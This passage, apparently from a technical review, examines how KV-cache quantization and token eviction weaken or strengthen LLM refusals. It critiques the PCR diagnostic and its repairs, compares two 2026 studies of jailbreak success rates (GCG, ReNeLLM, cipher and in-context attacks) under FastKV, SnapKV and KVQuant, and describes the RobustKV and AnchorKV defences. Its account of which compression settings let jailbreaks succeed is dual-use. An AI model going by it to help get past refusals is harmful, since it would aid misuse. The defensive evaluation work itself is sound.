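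The noise model could explain a steep rise, but not a rise to 91.8%. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a positive margin makes it negative less than half the time, however strong the noise is. Losses of 90% therefore require an error that shifts most requests in the same direction, or a judge that labels broken replies as compliant. Erasing a channel would cause a consistent shift, because every request would lose the same signal, so the worked example fits the large losses better than the noise model does.

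### Which layers, and which half of the cache

To locate the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, with a single scale for the layer, keeping the others at 16 bits. They used 63 prompts of their own, a mix of harmful requests, attempts to extract private data, and jailbreaks. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding layer 0 alone flipped 33 of 48 refusals (68.8%), compared with 33.3% when they rounded every layer except layer 0.

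Yi-1.5-9B showed no such bottleneck. Its most sensitive layer, 31, flipped 23.5% of refusals, and 33 of its 48 layers flipped more than 10% each. These percentages are based on 34 refusals, so four flips put a layer above 10%. When the researchers repeated the scan with AdvBench, which gave them 478 refusals, no layer of Yi flipped more than 5.9%. The spread over 33 layers therefore depends heavily on the prompts. Qwen's bottleneck remained on AdvBench, where layer 0 flipped 82.9% of refusals.

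The AdvBench scan also found that Qwen's last layer was a second weak layer, flipping 56.3%. With per-token rounding, the last layer flipped none, while layer 0 flipped 96.9%. The diagnostic scan uses the coarser per-tensor scale because it exposes more damage, but some of that damage would not occur in a service that rounds per token.

The two patterns also differ in where the flipped replies depart from the original refusals. At 4 bits, all 465 of Qwen's flipped replies departed at the first token, but only 4 of Mistral-7B's 50 did. Mistral's median departure was at the sixth token, still within the first few tokens on which safety training has most of its effect.

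A separate experiment rounded only the keys or only the values. At 4 bits, rounding the keys removed 475 of Qwen's 515 refusals, and rounding the values removed 3. The attention formula may explain the difference. An error in a key changes a score before the softmax exponentiates it, so the model can attend to the wrong tokens, whereas errors in the values of different tokens partly cancel in the weighted average. The rounding errors were also much larger in Qwen's keys, with a mean squared error of 1.14 compared with 0.03 for the values.

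Xu and colleagues report that rounding the keys accounts for 76 to 102% of the lost refusals in eight of nine models. Three of those eight lost four refusals or fewer when both keys and values were rounded, too few to divide between the two. The key and value shares also don't add up to 100%. Mistral-7B lost 38 refusals with rounded keys, 29 with rounded values and 50 with both, so its values matter too. Phi-3.5-mini, the exception among the nine, lost more refusals with rounded values (17) than with rounded keys (11). DeepSeek-7B at 3 bits lost 133 refusals with rounded keys and 23 with rounded values, but 252 with both, more than the sum.

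Xu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link rounding to refusal. They computed a refusal direction for Qwen's layer 0 and one for Mistral's layer 3 from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how much of the rounding error lay along it. The result was 8.2 times as large for Qwen (7.50) as for Mistral (0.91). Most of that difference comes from the size of the total error, which was 4.5 times as large in Qwen (131.7 compared with 29.2). The share of the error's length along the refusal direction differed less, at 5.7% in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral.

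The researchers don't explain how they projected keys and values onto the refusal direction, which they measured in activations that have different coordinates. They also fixed the layer in advance, whereas the original work on refusal directions tested which candidate controlled refusal. The projection covers only two models, so it adds suggestive evidence to the layer scans but is weak evidence by itself.

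### Per-Channel Reduction and the three failure modes

The formula for PCR_MSE can't be applied directly, because nobody knows in advance which channels carry refusal. Xu and colleagues therefore measure refusals instead of errors. They take the critical layer, the one that flipped the most refusals in the scan, and round it once with a shared scale and once with a scale for each channel. Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR, is the share of flips that the separate scales prevent:

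PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale).

For Qwen, separate scales reduced the flips at layer 0 from 33 to 15, so PCR is 1 − 15/33 = 54.5%. A second measure, layer spread, is the number of layers that flip more than 10% or 20% of refusals when rounded alone.

They use these two numbers to distinguish three failure modes. In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal is encoded in ordinary channels that lose resolution because of a few outliers, and PCR is high. In "outlier-as-safety", refusal is encoded in the outlier channels, separate scales can't help, and PCR is low. In "multi-layer dilution", refusal depends on many layers, so repairing one isn't enough.

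The table gives the results on the researchers' own prompts, with the flips recalculated as counts.

| Model | Critical layer | Flips, shared scale | Flips, separate scales | PCR | Layers above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 8 of 34 | 4 of 34 | 50.0% | 33 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 33 of 48 | 15 of 48 | 54.5% | 8 of 28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 12 | 9 of 46 | 4 of 46 | 55.6% | 9 of 32 |
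| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 10 of 51 | 3 of 51 | 70.0% | 3 of 32 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14 | 4 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 75.0% | 0 of 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 13 of 38 | 3 of 38 | 76.9% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 16 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 87.5% | 5 of 30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 3 of 56 | 0 of 56 | 100% | 0 of 42 |

Gemma's perfect score means its flips fell from three to zero. One more flip with separate scales would have lowered Mistral-Small's score from 75% to 50%. Mixtral-8x7B, the ninth main model, has a published PCR of 88.9% on AdvBench, but only 40% on the calibration prompts.

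No model scored below 30%, the limit for outlier-as-safety, so the study contains no clear case of that mode. Xu and colleagues treat Qwen as a partial case, but their channel experiments on AdvBench don't fit that very well. Rounding only the 5% of channels with the largest values in layer 0 flipped 16.1% of Qwen's refusals, while rounding only the other 95% flipped 75.1%. So most of the damage could occur without rounding the outliers. Rounding random sets of 5% flipped none, so the outliers matter more than their number would suggest.

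DeepSeek illustrates the first mode better. In its critical layer, rounding only the outlier channels flipped no refusals, and rounding only the other channels flipped one. Rounding both sets together with a shared scale flipped 16, so the harm came from sharing the scale.

In the abstract of a companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the same researchers, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, argue that studies that find a single refusal direction and studies that find several are looking at two ends of one spectrum, from concentrated to distributed. They attribute a model's place on it to post-training, not architecture. The contrast between Qwen and Mistral supports the idea of a spectrum. The cause is harder to establish because the models come from different developers and differ in size, pretraining and architecture as well as in post-training.

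### The protocol and its repairs

The diagnostic protocol takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor and has four steps.

1. Round each layer separately at the intended precision, using at least 50 prompts, and find the critical layer.
2. Count the layers that flip more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals.
3. Compute PCR at the critical layer, with 20 prompts or more.
4. Look up the repair.

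The appendix contains the exact rules for step 4:

| PCR | Up to 3 layers flip over 20% | 4 or more layers flip over 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Critical layers at 16 bits | Critical layers at 16 bits |
| 30–70% | Top layer at 16 bits, Group-64 for the rest | Top 3 layers at 16 bits, Group-64 for the rest |
| Above 70% | Group-64 alone | Top 3 or 4 layers at 16 bits, Group-64 for the rest |

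None of the repairs changes the weights or requires training. The next table shows how well the repairs Xu and colleagues selected worked on AdvBench. The last column gives the calculated memory per cached number after the repair, assuming that Group-64 stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point for each block of 64.

| Model | Cache | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Average bits |
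|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | Layers 0–1 at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2-bit | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | Layers 0–14 at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 9.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3-bit | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4-bit | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 4.5 |
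| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | Group-64 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.5 |

Keeping two layers at full precision restored almost all of Qwen's refusals, whereas Group-64 left its flip rate at 88.2%. Group-64 nearly eliminated the damage to Gemma, but keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits left 79.2%. Mistral-7B still lost 7.3% of its refusals after its best cache repair. Llama had only about four flips before any repair, so its result is very weak evidence of whether the repair works.

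The common shortcut of choosing layers by how much attention they receive did not work for Qwen. It selected layers 5 and 22 and left the flip rate at 88.9%.

Protecting more layers doesn't always help either. Qwen's flip rate was 0.6% with layers 0 to 2 at 16 bits, but rose to 5.8% when the researchers also kept layer 3 at 16 bits. They suggest that a rounded layer works poorly with clean input from the layer below, though they didn't test this. An operator therefore has to try several combinations of protected layers.

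The published figures for extra memory are too low if the baseline is a plain low-bit cache. Xu and colleagues give 7% for Qwen, which is the share of layers protected (2 of 28). But each protected layer grows from 4 to 16 bits per number, so the whole cache grows by 21%, from 112 units (28 × 4) to 136 (2 × 16 + 26 × 4). The roughly 3% they give for Group-64 is a share of a 16-bit cache. Group-64 adds 32 bits per 64 numbers, or half a bit each, which increases a 4-bit cache by about 12% and a 2-bit one by 25%. The repaired caches are still far smaller than the original, and the repairs added less than 1% to response time in a test of Qwen on vLLM.

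The correction changes the conclusion for Phi-3.5-mini, because protecting 15 of its 32 layers raises a 3-bit cache to an average of 9.1 bits, three times its size. An ordinary 4-bit cache takes less than half as much memory and lost 4.8% of refusals, compared with 6.9% for the repaired cache. Yi's repaired 3-bit cache lost 5.4%, the same as its ordinary 4-bit cache, so the repair saved about half a bit per cached value. The protocol should compare every repair with raising the precision of the whole cache, an obvious alternative.

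Keeping all keys at 16 bits and rounding only the values to 4 bits would also protect Qwen, judging by the 3 flips in the values-only test. It would use an average of 10 bits per number, about twice as many as protecting two layers.

### KIVI and rotation

Xu and colleagues tested two existing quantizers that deal with outliers. One of them, KIVI, gives every key channel its own scale and rounds values in groups of 32. At 2 bits it cut Gemma's flip rate from 91.8% to 2.9%, Mistral-Small's from 41.6% to 1.2% and Llama's from 58.1% to 17.6%. At 4 bits it cut Qwen's from 90.3% to 13.8%. KIVI didn't raise the flip rate in any test.

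KIVI also provides some of the best evidence that the location of the error matters. In Mistral-7B at 2 bits, it slightly raised the mean squared error over the whole cache, from 0.918 to 0.928, but reduced the flip rate from 80.2% to 46.3%. In Phi-3.5-mini, it doubled the error but halved the flip rate. If only total error mattered, the flip rate would not have improved in either model.

But PCR did not predict how much a model would gain from KIVI. DeepSeek and Qwen recovered nearly the same share of their lost refusals at 2 bits (22.1% and 22.5%), although their PCRs were 87.5% and 54.5%. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and recovery, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.14. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking does not hold for models in the middle and claim only that PCR predicts the direction of the effect. This is a weak test of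 PCR, because KIVI helped every model that had refusals to recover.

Per-channel scales also complicate the serving software. *No Token Left Behind* (2024), which proposes keeping important tokens at high precision and the rest at low precision, notes that a channel's scale depends on many tokens, so new tokens have to wait in a buffer until there are enough to round together as a block. Removing a token from a block later is awkward because it leaves blocks of unequal size. An operator who combines KIVI with eviction would have to solve this problem.

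To remove outliers before rounding, the software rotates the keys and values in each attention head by multiplying them by a fixed matrix that mixes all the channels. In two dimensions, the values 40 and 1 would become (40 + 1)/√2 = 29.0 and (40 − 1)/√2 = 27.6, which are close enough to share one scale. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, the software can undo it afterwards, leaving only the rounding error.

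At 2 bits, rotation reduced Gemma's flip rate from 91.7% to zero, Mistral-7B's from 80.2% to 47.3% and Llama's from 58.1% to 42.1%, but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%. These changes follow the order of the models' PCR values. Xu and colleagues explain Qwen's result by overlap between refusal and outliers, since mixing the channels would dilute those that carry refusal. At 4 bits, however, rotation lowered Qwen's rate by 11.7 points, more than any other model's. A single PCR value can't explain both results. Qwen's text was also so badly damaged at 2 bits that a change in its flip rate is hard to interpret.

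### Adding an instruction to refuse

A safety system prompt is easy to try. Xu and colleagues added an instruction to refuse requests involving illegal activity, violence or other harm, and rounded it along with the rest of the cache. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's flip rate dropped from 15.2% to 0.6%. These percentages have different denominators, because the instruction also increased the number of requests the model refused with its full cache from 328 to 512 out of 520. Even so, the number of lost refusals fell from 50 to 3. This was better than any cache repair tested on Mistral.

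DeepSeek's flip rate at 3 bits fell from 51.6% to 11.1%, while Qwen's at 4 bits fell only from 90.3% to 79.9%. At 2 bits, the instruction lowered the flip rate for five models and raised it for four, including Llama, where it went from 58.1% to 74.4%.

Xu and colleagues argue that the instruction helps models whose refusals depend on many layers, and that only preserving the critical layer can restore refusal in general. Mistral's recovery at 4 bits contradicts the second claim. The first claim relies on counting 40 vulnerable layers in Mistral-Small, which benefited from the instruction at 2 bits. However, the layer scan found no layer in that model that flipped more than 10%. Gemma also had no such layer, and it got worse with the instruction.

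AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so an operator would also have to test the instruction for over-refusal.

### Does the diagnostic choose the right repair?

Xu and colleagues' own rules and tables don't support their claim that PCR predicted the correct repair for all nine main models and one held-out model.

The table recommends Group-64 alone for Mistral-7B, without 16-bit layers, although the model's PCR is high and 12 of its layers flip more than 10% of refusals. This is because the exact rule counts only layers above 20%, and on AdvBench only layer 3 exceeds that. When the researchers combined Group-64 with 16-bit layers, the flip rate was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for Group-64 alone, though two of the three layers they protected were not among the most sensitive. But if PCR also comes from AdvBench, it is between 64% and 70%, depending on the table, and under the rule Mistral-7B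 would need a 16-bit layer.

The appendices add further inconsistencies for Yi-1.5-9B. Under the stated procedure, a model with its PCR of 50% needs at least one 16-bit layer, whatever its spread. The results table lists Group-64 alone as the prescribed repair, yet according to a passage in the appendix, the protocol would raise the number of bits. Group-64 was a reasonable repair, because it worked and Yi's PCR of 89.9% on 200 AdvBench requests would justify it, but the stated procedure didn't select it.

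Qwen and Phi-3.5-mini also depart from the rules, since both fall in the middle band, where the rule is to combine 16-bit layers with Group-64, but received only 16-bit layers. Qwen's results show how risky the 70% boundary is. Its PCR was 54.5% on the full set of calibration prompts, 70.6% on the first 20 of them, and 74.2% on AdvBench. An operator who measured either of the last two values would have chosen Group-64 alone, which would have left a flip rate of 88.2%.

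No PCR cut-off could have separated the models correctly. Yi had the lowest value and did well with Group-64, while Qwen and Phi had slightly higher values and received other repairs.

Llama-3.1-8B has a PCR of 70%, which suggests that finer scales should help, but with all layers at 3 bits, Group-64 increased the flips on Xu and colleagues' own prompts from 24 of 51 to 35. They blame multi-layer dilution, but their scan found no layer above 20% and only three above 10%, so Llama doesn't fit their own definition of it. On 200 AdvBench requests, Group-64 had the opposite effect, cutting the flip rate from 100% to 21.5%. In their appendix on limitations, they add that Llama hardly needs a repair at 4 bits, which is true but doesn't explain the reversal.

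The claim of perfect accuracy depends partly on what counts as correct. In the validation on 200 requests, Mixtral's PCR was 40% on the calibration prompts and 88.9% on the new ones. Xu and colleagues count this as a correct prediction because both values exceed 30%, although their rules prescribe different repairs for values below and above 70%. Every value in that validation exceeded 30%, so no prediction could have failed by this standard. Xu and colleagues also derived the thresholds from models in the same study.

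The held-out model, OLMo-2-7B, is therefore the only real test. Its critical layer was 13, where separate scales reduced the flips from six to none. The protocol prescribed Group-64, which lowered the flip rate from 64.3% to 1.8% on the researchers' prompts and from 58.0% to zero on 200 AdvBench requests. Keeping layer 13 at 16 bits recovered only two-thirds of the lost refusals. The prediction was correct, but recommending Group-64 for every model would also have been correct for OLMo-2. The usual 20 prompts had produced no flips, so the researchers needed the full set of 63.

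For an operator, the layer scan is the most useful part of the protocol because it reveals a bottleneck like Qwen's, which Group-64 can't repair. After the scan, testing candidate repairs directly is safer than inferring the right one from PCR. The candidates would include Group-64, KIVI, protecting a few layers, adding a safety instruction, and using one or two more bits for the whole cache. The operator can then compare flip rates at equal memory and retest the best repair on new requests, since its lead over the others on one small set of prompts may be due to chance.

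## Dropping cached tokens: harmful requests and jailbreaks

Unlike rounding, which adds a small error to every entry in the cache, eviction deletes some entries and leaves the rest exact, so its effect on refusal depends on which tokens it deletes. Two studies from 2026 tested eviction with jailbreaks. After compression, attacks succeeded more often in one study and usually less often in the other. Both teams attribute their results to the loss of the harmful words in the request.

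### How H2O, SnapKV and FastKV choose tokens

Eviction is possible because attention is very uneven. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* estimates that roughly 20% of tokens collect 80% of the attention. Deleting a token that no later token attends to would not change the output. Eviction schemes differ in how they score tokens and when they delete the low-scoring ones.

H2O scores each token by the total attention it has received from later tokens. As the model writes, H2O deletes the tokens with the lowest scores but keeps a window of recent ones, which have had little time to receive attention. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025), which compared compression methods on reasoning tasks, found that scores of this kind gave clearly better results than the alternatives.

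SnapKV scores tokens once, after the model has read the prompt. It uses the last tokens of the prompt as an observation window (64 tokens in the test by Chen and colleagues) and measures how much attention each earlier token receives from this window. It smooths the scores over neighbouring positions, so it tends to keep groups of tokens instead of isolated ones. Each attention head then keeps its own highest-scoring tokens, along with the window.

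FastKV processes all tokens up to a chosen layer, then passes only a fraction ρ of them to the remaining layers. For a prompt of L tokens, N = ρL tokens continue, rounded down. These are the last w tokens and the N − w earlier tokens with the highest attention scores. With 1,000 tokens, ρ = 0.25 and w = 8, for example, 250 tokens continue, 242 of them chosen by score. If N is no larger than w, as happens with very short prompts, all tokens continue.

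FastKV can change a refusal more directly than SnapKV because it removes tokens during prefill, so the later layers compute the first token of the reply without them. SnapKV normally deletes cache entries after prefill, too late to affect that first token.

### Attack success rises with FastKV

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, attacked Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write fluent jailbreaks. When Llama itself wrote the prompts, 44.0% of attacks succeeded with the full cache and 50.6% with FastKV at 25% retention. When Mistral-NeMo wrote them, FastKV raised the success rate from 29.9% to 63.2%. All four figures are averages over ten random seeds.

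Mistral's prompts were the weaker of the two attacks with the full cache but the stronger with FastKV. Ni and Lao suggest, without having measured it, that prompts that transfer between models spread their harmful content over more positions, giving eviction more of them to disrupt.

The rise with Mistral's prompts is too large and too consistent to be chance. The other rise, 6.6 points, is less certain, because it would be about seven prompts if the test set had 104, as in the later experiments.

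The main weakness is that Ni and Lao count any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can greatly overstate the loss of refusals after eviction. Ni and Lao also report that the compressed model sometimes replies with stock safety text, such as a list of mental-health resources unrelated to the request. Their scoring would count that reply as a jailbreak unless it included a listed phrase. Without a count of such replies, and if no harmful answer contained a listed phrase, the rise of 33 points is only an upper limit on the increase in harmful answers.

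Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Gupta, *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression*, as finding that eviction makes models less safe and that pinning policy tokens in the cache reduces this effect. Their one-sentence summary agrees with Ni and Lao on the direction of the effect but doesn't settle the question, and it gives no numbers to confirm the size.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Maintain Fundamental Abilities under KV Cache Compression?*, tested six compression methods on models from the Llama-3.1-8B family. Results on JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreak prompts, were stable when the methods kept more than 40% of the cache and changed steeply below that. Ni and Lao's 25% is well inside the unstable range, but a steep change in attack success there would fit either of the two opposed studies. Arithmetic and programming were similarly sensitive to compression, which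 suggests that general damage to the model contributes to the change.

### Attack success usually falls with SnapKV

In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5) with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They combined the requests with several types of jailbreak. GCG adds an optimized string of characters, ReNeLLM rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario, encoding attacks such as the Caesar cipher disguise the text, and the in-context attack shows the model examples of compliance. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

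The table gives some of their attack success rates, in percent. SnapKV's smallest and largest caches held 32 and 128 entries for GCG, 32 and 512 for ReNeLLM, 10% and 50% of the prompt for the Caesar cipher, and 128 and 1,024 entries for the in-context attack. KVQuant is a rounding method.

| Attack | Model | Full cache | SnapKV, smallest | SnapKV, largest | KVQuant, 4-bit | KVQuant, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
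| GCG | Llama 2 | 54 | 16 | 32 | 36 | 44 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 86 | 76 | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| ReNeLLM | Llama 2 | 27 | 0 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| ReNeLLM | Vicuna | 82 | 32 | 82 | 78 | 68 |
| ReNeLLM | Mistral | 90 | 30 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| ReNeLLM | Qwen2.5 | 78 | 24 | 68 | 0 | 76 |
| Caesar cipher | Llama 2 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Caesar cipher | Vicuna | 82 | 10 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Caesar cipher | Mistral | 54 | 22 | 32 | 42 | 52 |
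| Caesar cipher | Qwen2.5 | 92 | 22 | 78 | 6 | 92 |
| In-context | Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-context | Vicuna | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| In-context | Mistral | 80 | 84 | 86 | 84 | 86 |
| In-context | Qwen2.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the study's full tables, attacks other than the in-context attack succeeded less often with SnapKV than with the full cache in 59 of 74 comparisons, more often in 9 and equally often in 6. Five of the nine increases were in Llama 2, mostly with encoded requests, and these were up to 8 points. The in-context attack succeeded on one to four more prompts with SnapKV in 12 of 24 comparisons, and on the same number in the other 12.

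With 50 prompts, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The figures can also change for reasons other than deleted tokens, as Vicuna's GCG result shows. Vicuna's system prompt has 23 words and AdvBench requests are about a sentence long, so the whole attack probably fits into 128 cache entries. SnapKV would then have deleted nothing, yet the attack succeeded 80% of the time instead of 86%. The 27% for Llama 2 under ReNeLLM can't be a share of 50 prompts, so it is either a misprint or based on a different count.

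The largest falls are well beyond this noise. GCG's success on Llama 2 dropped from 27 of 50 prompts to 8 with a cache of 32 entries, and ReNeLLM's on Mistral from 45 to 15. Llama 2's system prompt, which asks for safe answers, is more than 70 words long, so 32 entries can't have held most of it. Attack success still fell, which would be surprising if losing the written safety instructions were the main effect.

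### KVQuant and the case of Qwen

KVQuant keeps every token and gives each key channel its own scale, much as KIVI does. In the 44 comparisons that exclude the in-context attack, attack success fell in 29, rose in 10 and stayed the same in 5. Apart from Qwen2.5 at 4 bits, it never fell by more than 18 points. Some attacks succeeded slightly more often. For example, the success rate of a second cipher attack rose from 88% to 92% on Mistral and from 72% to 76% on Vicuna at 4 bits.

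Qwen2.5 at 4 bits is the exception, with ReNeLLM falling from 78% to 0 and the Caesar cipher from 92% to 6%. Ma and colleagues call this near-perfect resilience. However, Xu and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding badly damaged the same model, and their classifier labelled most of its replies to harmful requests as compliant. A model that damaged can't give the clear and complete harmful answer needed to score a 10. If the model was also damaged in Ma and colleagues' tests, the two studies scored the same breakdown in opposite ways.

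That reading isn't certain, because separate key scales should protect Qwen fairly well, as they did with KIVI. Ma and colleagues also had to extend the software to support Qwen, and a bug in that code would produce much the same results. Qwen's scores on ordinary tasks at 4 bits would show which explanation is right, but Ma and colleagues report none for KVQuant or SnapKV.

### Refusals or broken replies

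The same problem affects the SnapKV results. Under Ma and colleagues' grading prompt, refusals and irrelevant replies both get the lowest score, and a partly harmful answer that scores 7 also counts as a failed attack. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't establish that the model refused more often, since it could also come from irrelevant replies or poorer answers.

The pattern across cache sizes suggests that in many cases the attacks failed because the model lost the ability to follow the request. ReNeLLM succeeded on Vicuna 32% of the time with 32 cache entries, 62% with 64, and close to the full-cache rate of 82% with 128 or more. Its success rates on Mistral and Qwen also recovered most of the way by 128 entries. Most models would fail to follow a long request cut down to 32 entries, whether or not it was harmful. Encoded requests are an even clearer case, because a model has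 to read nearly every character to recover the message. But Llama 2 doesn't fit this explanation, since the Caesar attack still succeeded 40% of the time when only 10% of the prompt remained. Either the retained tokens had already taken in the message's content during prefill, or the responses the judge counted as successes did not depend on decoding it.

On ordinary tasks, eviction can break a model's answers completely. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, capped the cache during decoding and compared seven schemes, including H2O and SnapKV. Without protection for the start and end of the prompt, every scheme scored close to zero on six models (an F1 of 0.064 or less, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer). Reserving 10% of the cache for each end restored 69 to 90% of the reference quality at 13% retention. Garcia's test differs from the usual SnapKV,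 which always keeps the end of the prompt, so it shows only that a compressed model can depend on a few structural tokens to work at all.

FastKV seems to do less general damage. In Ni and Lao's tests on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long inputs, it lowered the average score from 49.23 to 47.64. But keeping a quarter of a short jailbreak may leave only a dozen words, far fewer than a quarter of a long document. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, shorter prompts lost more accuracy. When retention dropped from 30% to 10%, accuracy fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 with one worked example in the prompt, but only from 0.75 to 0.5 with eight. A good LongBench score therefore can't show that the replies to Ni and Lao's attack prompts made sense.

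The two studies also differ in how they score nonsense, which Ni and Lao count as a jailbreak and Ma and colleagues count as a failed attack. Ma and colleagues chose their judge because keyword matching produced many false positives once they compressed the cache. Ni and Lao would probably have found a smaller increase with that judge, and Ma and colleagues would probably have found smaller falls, or even rises, with a keyword list. Nobody has published either set of rescored results.

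### Two explanations with the same premise

Both teams observe that, in a jailbreak, the text around the request attracts the model's attention. The harmful words therefore get low scores, and a scheme that keeps high-scoring tokens deletes them. Ni and Lao infer that the later layers then lack the evidence that would trigger a refusal, so the model complies. They call this refusal-evidence dilution. Ma and colleagues infer that the model can't comply because the deleted tokens contained what the attacker asked for, which they call malicious semantic eviction.

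Neither paper lists the tokens that the scheme deleted. Ma and colleagues show attention moving away from one request as GCG optimizes its string, and they plot Llama 2's activations in two dimensions. In the plot, harmful requests lie far from harmless ones with the full cache and close to them with SnapKV. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that SnapKV has removed the harmful meaning. But a model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would also be less likely to refuse, so the plot supports Ni and Lao's explanation equally well.

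They also describe one GCG attack that failed under SnapKV, with a reply that began "Sorry, I cannot". This is an odd example of a model losing track of the request, because the model evidently still detected something to refuse. If SnapKV deleted entries only after prefill, as it normally does, the model generated the first word using the full cache, so eviction can't have caused it.

Ni and Lao's explanation only works if the model loses whatever would have made it refuse but keeps enough information about the request to give a harmful answer. This is possible with FastKV, because every token takes part in the first layers and can pass information to the tokens that continue to later layers. But losing part of a request can also make it harmless. One AdvBench prompt asks for a script that exploits vulnerabilities in software. Without the word "exploits", the prompt could pass for one from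 a security engineer, and a helpful reply might describe how to find and patch the flaws. A keyword list would count that reply as a jailbreak too.

A direct test of the two explanations would force the software to keep the harmful words without changing the cache budget. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) already uses forced retention for other parts of the prompt. Keeping the harmful words should bring back refusals and lower attack success if eviction had hidden the reason to refuse, but raise attack success towards its full-cache level if eviction had hidden the task. The reverse test would delete only the harmful words from an otherwise complete cache.

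In either test, people would need to read the replies and sort them into refusals, harmful answers to the actual request, harmless answers to some other request, and unusable text. Ni and Lao's account predicts more harmful answers when the words are missing, while Ma and colleagues' account predicts more harmless answers to other requests and more unusable text. The researchers would also have to run SnapKV and FastKV on the same model with the same attacks. Both papers used AdvBench, but their models, attacks, eviction schemes and judges differed, so both explanations could be right for their own set-ups.

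Ma and colleagues also explain GCG's lower success by what they call gradient mismatch. GCG tunes its string to a model with a full cache, and that string may not work once compression changes the calculation. This would explain why KVQuant lowered GCG's success without deleting anything, and why even 8-bit rounding seemed to have an effect (from 54% to 44% on Llama 2, a difference of five prompts). Their evidence is a curve showing that the optimization succeeded on the full-cache model, which is weak evidence about the compressed one. They don't report results for strings tuned to the compressed model, which would test the idea. If the idea is right, compression would protect the model only as long as attackers ignored it. Gradient mismatch also can't explain why success fell for ciphers and ReNeLLM, which do not rely on gradients.

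### RobustKV, an earlier defence by eviction

Ma and colleagues call the protective effect accidental, but a team led by Jiang had already used it deliberately in 2024, in a defence called RobustKV. As Ni and Lao describe it, the defence is based on the premise that text added to get past a model's safeguards must attract more attention than the harmful request, which leaves the request among the lowest-ranked tokens. RobustKV therefore removes the lowest-ranked tokens, typically 20%, in every attention head. If an attacker makes the request attract enough attention to avoid removal, the model is also more likely to refuse it.

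The 2024 work also complicates the dispute over SnapKV. According to Ni and Lao, Jiang's team found that SnapKV at typical compression rates barely changed GCG's success rate, whereas Ma and colleagues saw the success rate fall from 54% to between 16% and 32% on Llama 2. The difference may arise because budgets of 32 to 128 entries are far smaller than operators would normally use for long conversations. A moderate SnapKV setting will probably give little protection.

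Ni and Lao raise three objections to RobustKV as a solution for compressed models. RobustKV reports no memory savings, so nobody knows whether it would work alongside a scheme that keeps only a quarter of the tokens. An attacker who understands the method can try to manipulate the attention ranking. The low ranking of harmful words is also only an observed pattern, so some jailbreaks, such as role play, might raise their rank.

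### AnchorKV

Ni and Lao's fix, AnchorKV, changes which tokens FastKV keeps by adding a measure of harmfulness that doesn't depend on attention. They applied Arditi and colleagues' method for finding the refusal direction to key vectors, because these are stored in the cache, where eviction takes place.

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, with 312 for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing. For each one, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording and the opposite intent. This matching matters, because otherwise the direction might reflect topic or sentence length. Ni and Lao averaged the keys over all tokens in each prompt, then took the difference between the two groups:

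v = mean key of harmful prompts − mean key of harmless prompts

This vector v is the anchor. They tried eight layers and chose layer 15, where the anchor separated the two groups best. On the test prompts, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. Both groups had negative scores, so zero could not serve as the boundary. They set the threshold θ at −0.99, halfway between the two medians (−0.66 and −1.32).

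When the compressed model reads a prompt, AnchorKV projects each token's key onto the anchor, which gives a harm score h. The excess over the threshold is

h⁺ = max(h − θ, 0),

and AnchorKV subtracts it from the token's attention score a:

new score = a − λ · ā · h⁺

Here ā is the average attention score of the tokens before the window, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token with h = −0.66 has an excess of 0.33, so its score drops by 0.33ā with λ = 1, 3.3ā with λ = 10, and 99ā with λ = 300. With λ = 0 the method is identical to FastKV.

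The first four tokens are exempt from the penalty because they usually serve as attention sinks. The 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores are also exempt, to preserve the main content of the prompt.

Ni and Lao then repeated the jailbreak test with one random seed and measured LongBench scores at each strength.

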